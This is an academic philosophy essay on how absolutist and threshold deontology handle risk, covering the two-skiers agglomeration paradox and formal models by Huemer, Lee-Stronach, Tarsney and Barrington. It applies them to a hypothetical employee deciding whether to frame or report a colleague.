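In the forged-evidence case, the employee knows that the colleague is innocent. Suppose instead that the employee finds real evidence that the colleague took bribes, and that reporting it would lead to a conviction and the same delay. The evidence is strong, but there is an 8% chance that the colleague is innocent, so even an employee who reports it honestly would risk sending an innocent person to prison. Assume that the constraint covers getting an innocent person convicted, even by honest means.

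Most of the debate about such cases concerns absolutists, who have the most trouble with them. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, presents their difficulty as a paradox. Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish a person for a crime they did not commit. An absolutist who agrees still has to decide what to do when the probability p of breaking this rule is between 0 and 1, and Huemer finds only three possible answers.

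### Three answers for an absolutist

An absolutist could forbid every act that has any chance of breaking a constraint, but this would rule out nearly everything. Courts could never convict anyone under an absolute ban on punishing the innocent, because no jury is ever certain of guilt. An absolutist about promises would have to forbid every act, since any act might break a forgotten promise.

An absolutist could instead forbid only acts that are certain to break the constraint, and let good enough consequences justify the rest. But almost nothing is certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply. It would not apply even to the forger. We stipulated that the colleague is innocent, but a real employee would have to admit a tiny chance that the colleague happened to commit the crime described in the forged evidence. This rule can also permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Suppose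 the employee knows that exactly one of two colleagues took a bribe, but not which one. Reporting either of them has a 50% chance of convicting an innocent person, so enough good could justify it, but no amount of good could justify reporting both, because that is certain to convict an innocent person.

The remaining answer is to set a risk threshold, t. If an act's probability of breaking the constraint is above t, the act is wrong whatever the consequences, but below t, good enough consequences can justify it. This is much more plausible, and criminal courts do something similar when they convict on strong but imperfect evidence. Its main difficulty is the agglomeration problem, that acts permitted individually can be forbidden together.

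### The two skiers

The best-known example comes from *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006). Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten innocent people, and you can stop a skier only by shooting him dead. You believe you ought to kill a deliberate murderer to save his victims, but may never kill someone who endangers others without knowing it. You cannot tell which kind of person either skier is.

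Suppose the risk threshold is 10%, and each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Each shot on its own is below the threshold, so you ought to take each one. But the chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.92 × 0.92, or 84.6%, which leaves a 15.4% chance that at least one is innocent. That is above the threshold, so you must not take both shots.

One might reply that the test applies only to single acts, and that each shot passes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a variant in which you have one bullet and are a good enough marksman to kill both skiers with it. That single act has a 15.4% chance of violating the constraint, so the threshold forbids it. The reply therefore implies that you may kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one, which is hard to believe.

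Many absolutists would reject the skiers example because they think it is permissible to kill an innocent person who threatens others' lives. Huemer therefore prefers the example of criminal punishment, where the prohibition is less controversial. The same arithmetic applies there. If the employee has evidence against two colleagues who each have an 8% chance of being innocent, a 10% threshold permits reporting either one but not both.

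### Two rights and two wrongs

Huemer states two principles that a risk threshold can violate. The first, Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong, is that if it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. The second, Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right, is the same with "inappropriate" in place of "appropriate".

The words "whether or not" exclude cases like that of a bomb disposal officer who can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but will set it off if she cuts both. Cutting the red wire is fine only if she leaves the blue one alone, so the case is not a counterexample. The skiers' case is different, because shooting one skier doesn't affect whether the other is innocent or how many people his avalanche would kill.

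A theory with an absolute prohibition and a risk threshold violates Two Rights, as the skiers show. A theory violates Two Wrongs if it gives absolute priority to achieving something and applies a threshold to the chance of achieving it. Huemer's example is a view that Derek Parfit called Perfectionism, on which no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose you have $20,000 to give away. Two artists each need $10,000 to keep working, and a charity could use any of the money to help poor people. If each artist has an 8% chance of producing a masterpiece and the threshold is 10%, each gift to an artist is a mistake, because the charity would do more good with the money. Yet the two gifts together have a 15.4% chance of producing a masterpiece, which is above the threshold, so making both takes priority over anything the charity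 could do.

So the paradox affects any view that gives one consideration lexical priority over another, meaning that no amount of the second can outweigh the first. Someone who gave lexical priority to preventing extinction, but only when the chance of success was above some minimum, would have the same problem as the Perfectionist.

An absolutist could reject Two Rights, but this seems desperate. The principle is only that you may do both acts if neither affects the case for the other. Without it, a person who has correctly decided about each act separately still doesn't know what to do.

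### A threshold for each possible victim

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the threshold should apply to each possible victim separately. If the constraint rests on what an individual is entitled to object to, then each skier can object only to his own risk of being wrongly killed. That risk is 8% for each of them, so you may shoot both, with one bullet or with two. Likewise, the employee may report both colleagues. This view fits well with the idea that constraints rest on what we owe to the victim.

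This reply doesn't help when one person faces several risks. Suppose the employee has evidence that the same colleague took bribes and, in an unrelated matter, sold trade secrets. If each conviction has an independent 8% chance of being wrongful, the colleague has a 15.4% chance of suffering at least one wrongful conviction. The employee may then report either crime but not both. Huemer made this objection in 2010, and Jackson and Smith made it when they returned to the subject in *The Implementation Problem for Deontology* (2016). Huemer concedes that such cases are rarer than cases with several victims, so the reply still makes some progress.

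Huemer's War Options example is a stronger objection. Joe is fighting a just war and can choose among three tactics, each of which would end the war and save many times more lives than it took. Killing non-combatants violates their rights, killing enemy combatants violates no one's rights, and the greatest permissible risk to any one person is 10%.

- Tactic 1: Joe shoots the brother of the enemy leader, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant.
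- Tactic 2: Joe bombs a building with 500 people inside. There is a 10% chance that they are all innocent and a 90% chance that they are all combatants.
- Tactic 3: Joe has a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile. Each city contains a million innocent people.

| Tactic | Expected number of innocent people killed | Greatest risk to any one innocent person | Verdict |
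|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shoot the brother | 0.101 | 10.1% | forbidden |
| 2. Bomb the building | 50 | 10% | may be justified |
| 3. Destroy a random city | 1,000,000 | 10% | may be justified |

If only Tactics 1 and 3 are available, Joe has to destroy a city to avoid a 10.1% risk of killing one innocent man. Changing the threshold does not help, because with a threshold of 1% we can just imagine a hundred cities.

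The same reasoning would let the employee get around the ban on framing. Suppose twenty innocent colleagues each do work that the project cannot continue without. The employee writes a program that picks one of them at random and sends the police forged evidence against that person, and the employee never learns whom it picked. Each colleague faces a 5% risk, which is below the threshold, so the absolute ban does not apply even though an innocent person is certain to go to prison.

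A defender could add a limit on the total risk to everyone, but that would again forbid shooting both skiers. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) explains the difficulty by an ambiguity in whom we owe our duties to. We might owe them to specified people, or to people in general, whoever they turn out to be. If we owe them to specified people, shooting both skiers is permitted, but so is the employee's random draw. If we owe them to whoever turns out to be the victim, the draw is wrong because somebody will certainly be framed, but shooting both skiers is also wrong because the chance of killing somebody innocent is above the threshold. Most people want to permit the shooting and forbid the draw, and neither interpretation gives both verdicts.

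Some philosophers accept that hiding a victim's identity can matter. *Ex-ante deontology*, one of the views compared in *People in Suitcases* (2022), permits pushing someone off a footbridge to save others when nobody can tell who is who, but forbids it when everyone can. This is easier to accept if each person, not knowing where they are, would want the push because it improves their own chance of survival. Joe can't use that defence, because he exposes the people in the ten cities to a risk of death and gives them nothing in return.

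### Counting all of a person's risks together

Another reply keeps a single threshold but applies it to the total risk from everything a person does. Huemer attributes roughly this view to Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008). You may shoot the second skier if you haven't shot the first, but if you have, the second shot would take your total risk above the threshold. The case then no longer violates Two Rights, because whether you may take the second shot depends on whether you took the first.

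This is consistent, but you would have to let ten people die because of a skier you had already dealt with on the other side of the mountain. The view does worse when there are many acts. Huemer imagines a court system that convicts only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is below one thousandth of the risk threshold. If the threshold is 10%, that chance must be below one in 10,000, a far stricter standard than any real court could meet. If each conviction carried a risk close to that limit, the chance of at least one wrongful conviction would pass 10% after about 1,050 convictions, so a country that holds millions of trials would have to stop punishing people almost immediately.

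It is also unclear whose acts count. If other people's acts count, a jury must demand stronger evidence because of verdicts reached by juries in other cities. If only a person's own acts count, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. In Huemer's example, one jury may convict at a 95% probability of guilt, while another needs 99% because it previously convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence. Similarly, an employee who reported a suspected thief last year would need better evidence to report the colleague now. It is hard to see why last year's suspect should affect what this year's suspect is entitled to, even if repeated risk-taking can be evidence about a person's character.

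### Intention and double effect

Some absolutists hope to avoid thresholds by appealing to intention. The doctrine of double effect distinguishes harm that a person intends from harm that they merely foresee as a side effect. If the absolute prohibition covers only intentional harm to innocent people, an absolutist could forbid any chance of violating it without forbidding nearly every act, since most acts, such as driving a friend to the airport, involve no intention to harm anyone. A pilot attacking a military target may not know whether civilians will die, but he can know that he does not intend to kill any.

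Jackson and Smith object that people cannot be completely certain of their own intentions, since some may be unconscious. Huemer suggests that the absolutist could answer by counting only conscious intentions.

A more serious problem is that people sometimes intend to harm someone who may or may not be innocent. The employee who reports the colleague intends the conviction, because the conviction causes the delay. The only doubt is whether the colleague is innocent, and the employee can't resolve it by examining their own intentions. The absolutist still has to say how high a chance of innocence rules out the act, and has the same three answers to choose from.

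Huemer shows that the prohibition would excuse far too much if it covered only acts in which harming *an innocent person* is part of the plan. It would clear the employee who reports honest evidence, since the plan works just as well if the colleague is guilty. But Huemer describes a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering, knowing that many civilians will die. Defenders of double effect treat this as a standard example of what the doctrine forbids. The pilot could say that he did not care whether his victims were innocent, because the bombing would have been just as frightening if everyone in the city had been a soldier. The forger could say the same about the colleague. To condemn them, we have to hold that the prohibition also covers intentionally harming someone you have good reason to believe is innocent, which again raises a question about probability, namely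 how good that reason must be.

The doctrine of double effect therefore resolves the worry about side effects fairly well, but it does not help with the cases that matter most here, where someone deliberately harms a person who may be innocent.

### One choice or many

Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, argues that each choice has to pass the test separately. Deontologists already refuse to trade one violation against another, holding that a person may not lie now even to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. Tarsney argues that if morality judges one choice at a time, we don't need to ask separately whether a series of choices carries too much risk, so if you may shoot each skier, you may shoot both.

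Tarsney says the same about a marksman who could shoot the skiers separately but decides to use one bullet. He compares this to a panel of four buttons: one sends a friend a white lie, one steals $1,000 from a large corporation for charity, one does both, and one does neither. Someone who presses a button makes one movement but two separate decisions, just as the marksman decides separately about each skier.

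This does not work if the only options are to kill both skiers with one bullet or to spare both. There is then only one choice, its risk is 15.4%, and the threshold forbids it. On Tarsney's view, whether you may kill both with one bullet depends on whether you could also have killed just one of them. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive, but thinks an absolutist has to accept something at least as bad. His argument goes in small steps:

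1. A person may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others.
2. If so, a thousand people acting independently may each do the same, with different victims and different groups of ten.
3. If so, one person may do it a thousand times in a lifetime.
4. If so, that person may do it a thousand times at once, by pressing a thousand buttons.
5. If so, the person may press a master button that does the work of all thousand.
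6. If so, the person may press the master button even if there are no separate buttons.
7. If so, the person may press it even if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
8. If so, the person may press it even knowing the names of those ten people.

The conclusion is that one may kill ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000, which no absolutist can accept. Denying the first step would bring back the ban on nearly everything. Denying the third would give each person a lifetime budget of moral risk. Denying the seventh, which moves from risk to certainty, is hard to justify because a thousand independent risks of 1% already carry about a 99.996% chance of killing at least one innocent person. Tarsney thinks the sixth step is the least bad one to deny, and his own view requires denying it.

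A threshold deontologist can accept this conclusion if the threshold is low enough. For example, if the threshold is 1,000 lives saved for each person killed, killing ten people to save 10,000 just meets it.

In Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, there is a formal proof of a related result. It concerns absolutists who forbid an act because of its own features, regardless of what else the person could do. Their rule cannot meet all of these conditions:

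- It gives a verdict on every act.
- It permits some acts that might break a constraint.
- It absolutely forbids some acts that are not certain to break one.
- It treats morally equivalent acts alike.

Individually permitted risks can add up to a total that the rule forbids. Lee-Stronach argues that absolutists can avoid this result by comparing an act with the alternatives, though they need an unorthodox decision theory. Numerical repairs of this kind have their own problems. Martin Smith points out in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that if a death has infinite negative value, a drug with a 20% risk of killing the patient is no worse than one with a risk of one in 100 million. The alternative is to put an upper limit on the value of lesser goods, but Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023) find many problems with this approach in *Absolutism and its Limits*.

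### Why 10%?

The examples have used a risk threshold of 10% because absolutists have not offered a better number. Jackson and Smith (2016) object that any such threshold is arbitrary. Tarsney divides this objection into two questions. The first is why an act should suddenly become forbidden when its risk rises slightly, say from 27% to 28%. The second is why the threshold should be there and not somewhere else.

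Ellis and Alexander made a similar objection to harm thresholds, and the reply that the threshold is vague can be made here too. But the objection is more serious for an absolutist, because so much depends on the exact probability. Suppose reporting the colleague were certain to save all 8.2 billion people. With a threshold of 10%, the employee could report a colleague who had a 9.9% chance of being innocent, but would have to let everyone die if the chance were 10.1%. A 0.2-point difference in the chance of a wrongful conviction should not matter that much.

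Tarsney derives one threshold from a general principle of rational choice. In the simplest cases, the threshold forbids an act that is at least 50% likely to break a constraint when a safe alternative exists. This answers the objection that the threshold is arbitrary, but a judge who relied on it alone could sentence a defendant with a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney treats 50% as the most risk a deontologist could ever allow and leaves room for stricter limits, though these would need their own justification.

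### How much of this applies to threshold deontology

Huemer's own solution is to give constraints finite weight. If the certainty of breaking a constraint counts against an act with weight W, then a probability p of breaking it counts with weight p × W. Threshold deontologists can easily accept this because they already give no constraint infinite weight.

Suppose the threshold of 1,000 lives for framing an innocent person also applies to getting one convicted on honest evidence. If there is an 8% chance that the colleague is innocent, the report must save at least 80 lives in expectation. With a δ of one in 100 million, the delay saves 82, so the employee may report the colleague. If the chance of innocence were 9%, the report would have to save 90, and the employee would not be permitted to make it. The forger, whose p is 1, would still have to save 1,000.

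Agglomeration is not a problem for the rule here. Suppose the employee could report two colleagues, each with an 8% chance of being innocent, and each conviction would separately lower the odds of extinction by δ. Together, the two reports would save 164 lives and would need to save 160 to be permissible, so the employee may make both. The rule can also permit criminal courts, since a very small chance of convicting an innocent person counts for very little and the benefits of punishing the guilty can outweigh it.

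Tarsney objects that this kind of weighing gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology. That seems too strong, because someone who accepts the 1,000-life threshold would still refuse to frame one colleague to stop a gang from framing five others.

The skier case raises a more practical problem. Suppose the constraint against killing an innocent threat also has a threshold of 1,000 lives. An 8% chance of innocence would lower that threshold to 80 lives, so you could not shoot even one skier to save ten people. The shot is permissible only if the original threshold is 125 lives or fewer. Yet many people who think that killing an innocent person takes an enormous justification would still shoot someone who is 92% likely to be a mass murderer. They could set a much lower threshold for innocent threats than for innocent bystanders. Or they could reject scaling the constraint in proportion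 to the probability of breaking it, and say that it does not apply below a 10% risk and applies in full above it.

A sharp cut-off like that brings the paradox back even though nothing has infinite weight. You may shoot either skier, because each shot carries a risk below 10%. Shooting both carries a 15.4% risk, so the full threshold of 1,000 lives applies, and you would save only twenty. The employee's two reports produce the same conflict, because 164 is also less than 1,000. The conflict disappears only if the two acts together save at least 1,000 lives. Lee-Stronach notes that Jackson and Smith extended their argument to moderate deontology in 2016. Their argument works against a moderate view with this kind of cut-off, but not against one on which the constraint's weight rises steadily with p.

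A threshold deontologist cannot solve this by making the cut-off vague, though vagueness seemed to help with the question of how many lives are enough. Small risks can add up to a total well above any vague range. If the employee reported a hundred people, each with a 1% chance of being innocent, the risk from each report would be clearly below 10%, but the chance of at least one wrongful conviction would be 63%.

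## Numerical models of constraints under risk

A constraint whose weight rises steadily with the chance of breaking it has different implications from one that takes effect at 10%, and cases like the two skiers do not show which is better. Several philosophers have turned their proposals into formulas that yield a verdict for every combination of p, δ and number of lives. The five models compared below yield the same verdicts on many of the risks people ordinarily take, but different verdicts on the employee's case.

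### Putting a number on a constraint

Decision theorists call the number that measures an outcome's value its utility. In their notation, the expected utility of an act A with possible outcomes O is:

EU(A) = Σ Pr(O | A) × u(O)

Under orthodox decision theory, people should choose an act with the highest expected utility. An outcome's description can include a broken constraint, so "humanity survives" and "humanity survives, and the employee framed someone" are different outcomes, and the second has a lower utility.

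An absolutist might make the utility of breaking a rule infinitely low. Tarsney describes a 2010 model by Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele in which doing something absolutely forbidden has a utility of minus infinity and doing something absolutely obligatory has a utility of plus infinity. As the example of the risky drugs showed, infinite values make a large risk no worse than a tiny one.

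An infinite penalty meant to forbid framing an innocent person in all circumstances can end up permitting the forgery. A real employee who forges nothing still has some tiny chance of getting an innocent person convicted, perhaps through a careless remark to the police. Any chance of minus infinity, however small, has an expected value of minus infinity, so staying honest gets the same score as forging the evidence. Lee-Stronach points out that when all the options tie, the decision rule permits all of them. Tarsney notes that if each option also has some chance of fulfilling an absolute duty, the sum includes both plus and minus infinity and is undefined.

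These failures don't refute absolutism, because the numbers only represent a moral view. When a follower of Kant refuses to lie, the reason isn't that lies contain an infinite quantity of badness. Lee-Stronach uses numbers because people judge small probabilities badly. A model lets us start from cases with known outcomes, where our judgements are more reliable, and work out what those judgements imply for cases with uncertain outcomes.

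### Weight times probability

The simplest repair is Huemer's finite weight, on which a chance p of violation counts as p × W. If we measure W by the number of lives it takes to outweigh a certain violation, and N is the number of people the act would save if it worked, the employee may act when

δ × N ≥ p × W

When W is 1,000 and p is 1, this is the expected-harm reading of the threshold. That reading forbids the forgery and barely permits the honest report.

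As Lazar says in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, it would be absurd to treat a very small chance of killing someone on a drive to the shops as just as strong a reason against acting as a certain killing. Our reasons must somehow get weaker as the probability falls, and the obvious way to weaken them is to multiply their strength by that probability.

The main drawback comes from N. An act that is certain to violate the constraint is permissible once N reaches W/δ, which for the forgery is 1,000 × 100 million, or 100 billion people. If the population stays at today's level and people live for 80 years, about that many will live in the next thousand years. An employee who counted them all could frame the colleague for a one in 100 million chance of success. If 100 trillion lives were at stake, a chance of one in 100 billion would be enough. Raising W to a million only requires N to be a thousand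 times larger. However small δ is, some population is large enough to justify the forgery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this sensitivity to small probabilities of enormous outcomes among the problems with maximising expected utility in ethics.

If the employee has to maximise expected utility, the model also makes forging the evidence obligatory, not just permissible, once the expected saving passes 1,000 lives. Lazar objects in *Duty and Doubt* that Colyvan, Cox and Steele's approach, like several others, never permits doing less than the best. He adds that it offers deontologists no argument for adopting expected utility. Some deontologists reject multiplying the stakes by their probability at all.

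### Ranking the constraint first

An absolutist can avoid infinite values by giving each act two scores. In Lee-Stronach's lexicographic model, the first score measures how well an act respects the higher-ranked consideration, and the second measures how well it does on everything ranked lower. We compare acts by the expected value of their first scores, and use the second only to break ties.

Lee-Stronach's example is an official who can raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. Passengers would enjoy the higher speed, but the official thinks no amount of enjoyment could justify a pedestrian's death. Raising the limit will almost certainly make pedestrians more careful, but would be very dangerous if it didn't.

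| Option | Chance that pedestrians are careless | Safety score if they are | Expected safety score | Passenger score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit | 0.1% | −1,000 | −1 | 1 |
| Keep the limit | 45% | −2 | −0.9 | −1 |

The official must keep the limit, because −0.9 is higher than −1. The passengers' enjoyment would not matter even if there were a billion of them. To keep such remote risks from deciding everything, Lee-Stronach has the official ignore any possibility that is too improbable compared with the most likely alternative, for example one with odds below 1 to 99. The official then ignores the 0.1% chance, so the expected safety score for raising the limit becomes 0, and the official should raise it.

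This is a strange improvement, because raising the limit was the more dangerous option in expectation, and the official now chooses it because they ignore the danger. They would choose it even if the score for careless pedestrians were −1,000,000. Lee-Stronach defends this on practical grounds. He argues that busy people with limited information will protect the public better if they don't consider every remote possibility, so the right cut-off is whichever would work best as a general policy, and it can vary with the stakes. He concedes that this defence would not apply to someone better at handling small probabilities.

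If the constraint against framing takes strict priority over saving lives, the model forbids the forgery at every δ, even δ = 1. The forgery is certain to violate the constraint, so the violation can't be ignored as improbable, and the 8.2 billion lives don't affect the result. With a cut-off of 1 to 99, the model also forbids the honest report, because an 8% chance of innocence is odds of about 1 to 11.5, which exceeds the cut-off.

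The result here depends entirely on the order of the rankings. An employee who ranked human survival first and the constraint second would have to forge the evidence for any δ they did not ignore. A threshold deontologist could put both on the same level, with one framing equal to 1,000 deaths, but calculations within that level would then work as they do in Huemer's model.

In 2025, Smith proposed keeping the two scores but ignoring risks when the outcome would be abnormal enough, rather than improbable enough. An outcome is more abnormal, roughly, the more explaining it would need. This might help with a problem raised earlier. If a colleague turned out to be innocent despite several independent pieces of good evidence of guilt, that would need explaining. If a program picked one of twenty innocent colleagues at random to frame, its choice would need no special explanation, even though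 that colleague had only a 5% chance of being picked. A rule that ignored only abnormal outcomes could therefore permit an honest report and forbid the random draw, and it would still forbid the forgery.

### A ceiling on value

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that an absolutist can use orthodox expected utility theory. Lee-Stronach's thesis illustrates this with a choice between a charity that saves a life and one that cures headaches. Saving a life is worth 10 units. Each headache cured adds less value than the one before, and the total approaches 10 without reaching it, so no number of cured headaches is worth as much as a life.

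Probabilities then need no special treatment. If saving a life is worth 10, a donation for mosquito nets that has only a 1% chance of saving one is worth 0.1. A donation that is certain to cure thousands of headaches might be worth 5, so the donor should cure the headaches, even though no number of cured headaches is worth as much as a life.

The same idea can represent a constraint. Let all the good an act can do be worth at most 100, and let a violation cost 1,000. If a rescue is certain to succeed, the largest risk of violation it can justify is given by

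100 ≥ 1,000 × p, so p ≤ 10%

If the rescue has only a chance δ of succeeding, its value is at most 100 × δ, and

100 × δ ≥ 1,000 × p, so p ≤ δ/10

A rescue with an even chance of success justifies at most a 5% risk of violation, and one with a 1% chance justifies at most a risk of one in 1,000. The model never permits a violation that is certain (p = 1), because the chance of success, δ, would have to be 10, and no probability exceeds 1. At a δ of one in 100 million, the forgery's expected benefit is at most 0.000001, while its disvalue is 1,000. A larger population does not change this result, because even saving everyone is worth no more than 100.

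In Huemer's model, the honest report was barely permissible at an 8% chance of innocence. Here that chance would have to be at most one in a billion.

The 10% limit has a better basis than the similar risk thresholds that gave absolutists so much trouble. It follows from the ratio of 100 to 1,000, and applies only to the greatest possible good. Lesser goods justify smaller risks, with no sudden jump. But the agglomeration problem returns in another form. The employee might have two honest reports to make, each certain to save enough people to be worth 95, and each with an 8% chance of convicting an innocent person. The risk counts 80 against each report, so the employee may make either one. Making both is forbidden, because the combined risk counts 160 against a benefit of at most 100.

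Lee-Stronach discusses a similar case, in which the donor who has just cured thousands of headaches receives another $1,000. If the earlier cures count, the next batch adds only about 0.001, so the money should go to the mosquito nets. If they don't count, the next batch is worth 5 again, so the money should go to curing headaches. If earlier acts never count, we get the silly result that a donor does more good by paying in instalments, but always counting them could mean that every headache anyone has ever cured makes the next cure less valuable. Lee-Stronach would count acts together only when the people they could help are competing for the donor's aid.

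He borrows this notion of competition, and a reason for having a ceiling, from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. A person with a headache could not reasonably ask someone else to die to cure it, so complaints as minor as headaches do not add up against a life. Lazar uses the same idea in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, and says that serious harms do add up, so we should save the legs of a large enough number of people rather than one person's life. But people who will die if the model is built have at least as much to lose as a colleague who will go to prison. The argument for capping the value of curing headaches is therefore no reason to cap the value of saving their lives, and a defender of the ceiling would need a different argument.

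The ceiling also rules out acts that nobody would object to. Suppose the employee could drive across town to deliver an honest warning that has a one in 100 million chance of preventing extinction. If the drive has a one in 10 million chance of killing a pedestrian, and a killing again has a disvalue of 1,000, the risk has an expected disvalue of 0.0001. That is a hundred times the expected value of the warning, so the employee is not permitted to go. Yet if saving one life is worth about 1, and setting a child's broken arm is worth a thousandth of that, the employee is permitted to make the same drive to take the child to hospital. It is hard to believe that treating a broken arm justifies the drive if a chance of saving humanity does not.

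### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney's model needs much less information than the others. It requires a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best, but not the distances between them. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to lead to something at least that good, and for some outcome it is more likely to. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both have the same chance of paying at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2. Tarsney argues that nobody should choose a dominated option, because any reason for choosing it is at least as good a reason for choosing the option that dominates it.

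To apply this to constraints, he imagines having tickets to a big game and half remembering a promise to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house. From best to worst, the outcomes are keeping a promise, seeing the game without having promised, painting without having promised, and breaking a promise. If p is the probability that he promised, his chances of doing at least this well are:

| Outcome | If he paints | If he goes to the game |
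|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 1 | 1 |
| Painting without having promised | 1 | 1 − p |
| Seeing the game without having promised | p | 1 − p |
| Keeping a promise | p | 0 |

Painting dominates when no entry in its column is smaller than the one beside it. Only the third row could fail this condition, and it meets it if p is at least 1 − p, that is, if p is at least one half. The cut-off is the same whether breaking the promise has a value of minus infinity or −9,001. It is close to probabiliorism, a rule from Catholic moral theology that a person may take a morally risky option only if it is more likely than not to be permissible.

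The cut-off is lower if the risky act might turn out worse for reasons other than breaking a constraint. If Tarsney's team has a one in three chance of losing, and losing would make the game less enjoyable than painting, the cut-off is 0.4. In general, let s be the chance that the risky act turns out better than the safe one if it breaks no constraint. The safe act dominates when p is at least (1 − p) × s, so the cut-off is s/(1 + s).

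In the case of the honest report, if convicting a guilty colleague does no good except by delaying the AI model, s is one in 100 million, and the employee is not permitted to make the report if the chance of innocence is about that high or higher. If punishing someone who took bribes is good in itself, s is 1, and the cut-off returns to one half. A modest but reliable benefit therefore matters far more than a slim chance of saving humanity, because the numerical model does not account for how much better one outcome is than another.

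For an absolutist, refraining dominates forging because forging is certain to break the constraint. A threshold deontologist may instead think that refraining when the forgery would have saved everyone is the worst outcome, worse than framing the colleague for nothing. Refraining then has a chance δ of the worst outcome and forging has none, so refraining does not dominate. Forging does not dominate either, because it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Tarsney tentatively believes that avoiding dominated options is the only requirement of rational choice under uncertainty. On that view, the employee could do either, however small δ is. Tarsney also shows that a person who is very uncertain about everything else that affects the value of their options will find more of them dominated, so a fuller description of the case might rule one out.

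Tarsney worries most that the simple version applies the same cut-off to telling a white lie and to punishing an innocent person. He admits that making the cut-off depend on both the probability and the seriousness of the violation pushes a deontologist back towards multiplying the two.

### Rounding the expected violation

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) tries to let seriousness matter while keeping constraints absolute. The paper argues for training AI systems with absolute constraints, but the model would work just as well for a person. As in Lee-Stronach's model, each act has one score for the duties it upholds or violates and another for the value it produces, but Barrington rounds the expected duty score to the nearest multiple of some number n. If two acts tie after rounding, the model ranks them by expected value.

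Let one framing score −1, and let n be 0.2. The honest report has an expected duty score of −0.08, which rounds to 0. This ties with doing nothing, so the 82 expected lives count in its favour and the employee may make the report. The forgery scores −1, which rounding does not change, so under the model the employee may not commit it at any δ or for any population.

Because the rounding comes after the multiplication, a small chance of a large violation still counts. If a killing also scores −1, a 1% risk of killing one person scores −0.01 and rounds to 0, while a 1% risk of killing a billion people scores −10 million. A rule that ignored all 1% chances would treat the two risks alike, which is one of the objections Barrington raised against such rules in 2022.

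Rounding also helps when every option is seriously wrong. If one act has a 45% chance of killing someone and another has a 45.1% chance but would cure a billion headaches, a strict ranking requires the first act. With rounding, both score −0.4, and the second act is better because it cures the headaches. Rounding fails to help only when the extra risk pushes an act past a rounding point.

Barrington acknowledges a drawback of the model in the case of Ronnie, who is aiming a 100-chamber revolver with one loaded chamber at Amber. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If any other chamber is next, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nobody else is in danger. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. He should not pull the trigger if he knows the loaded chamber is next, because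 he would be killing her, or if he knows it isn't, because he would be scaring her for nothing. But he doesn't know which chamber is next, the 1% risk of killing her rounds to 0, and enough other lives are at stake that under the model he should pull the trigger.

Ronnie violates decision theory's sure-thing principle: if you ought to do something whether or not some fact is true, you ought to do it when you don't know whether it's true. Barrington replies that Ronnie's uncertainty makes the risk small enough to take and preserves his reason to take it. That explains the verdict, but Ronnie still knows that he would decide against pulling the trigger as soon as he learned anything about the chamber.

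The choice of n, which Barrington leaves to context, is a bigger worry for the forgery. If n were 3, even an act certain to frame someone would round to 0, and the employee would be permitted to do it. An employee who believes that humanity is in danger may well think that the context calls for coarse rounding. Barrington also suggests rounding more finely for someone who has already taken some risks, so that nobody can split a forbidden act into many small permitted ones. This would bring back the lifetime budget of moral risk.

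### Where the models part

The table applies each model to six choices, using the numbers above. It assumes that each act has only the benefits listed, that killing and framing have the same weight, and that an absolutist uses the dominance model.

| Act | Weight × probability | Ranking with a cut-off | Ceiling | Dominance | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a dying neighbour to hospital, with a one in 10 million chance of killing a pedestrian | permits | permits | permits | permits | permits |
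| Get someone convicted who is 60% likely to be innocent, to save one life | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Make the honest report, with an 8% chance of innocence and a δ of one in 100 million | permits | forbids | forbids | forbids | permits |
| Forge the evidence, with a δ of one in 100 million and 8.2 billion lives at stake | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |
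| Forge the evidence, with the same δ and a trillion lives at stake | permits | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Forge the evidence, certain to save 8.2 billion | permits | forbids | forbids | forbids | forbids |

Multiplying by probability does not explain the disagreement about a trillion lives, since the ceiling model multiplies too. Both it and Huemer's model permit an act when

δ × V(N) ≥ p × W

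where V(N) is the value of saving N people. In Huemer's model V(N) is just N, so it can grow as large as we like. With a ceiling it stops at 100. The ranking, dominance and rounding models reach the same verdict by never letting lives outweigh a certain violation at all. What divides the models is whether saving more people can always add enough value to outweigh a certain violation.

A threshold deontologist can accept only Huemer's model in the last row of the table, because they think the employee may frame one person if doing so is certain to save everyone. But they could still put a ceiling on value, as long as they set it above 1,000. With a ceiling of 100,000, saving everyone for certain easily outweighs the framing, but a rescue with a chance below 1% is worth less than 1,000 no matter how many people it would save.

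One curve with this shape is V(N) = 100,000 × N/(N + 99,000), which makes saving 1,000 people worth exactly 1,000. The smallest δ that would justify a certain framing is then:

| People in danger | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
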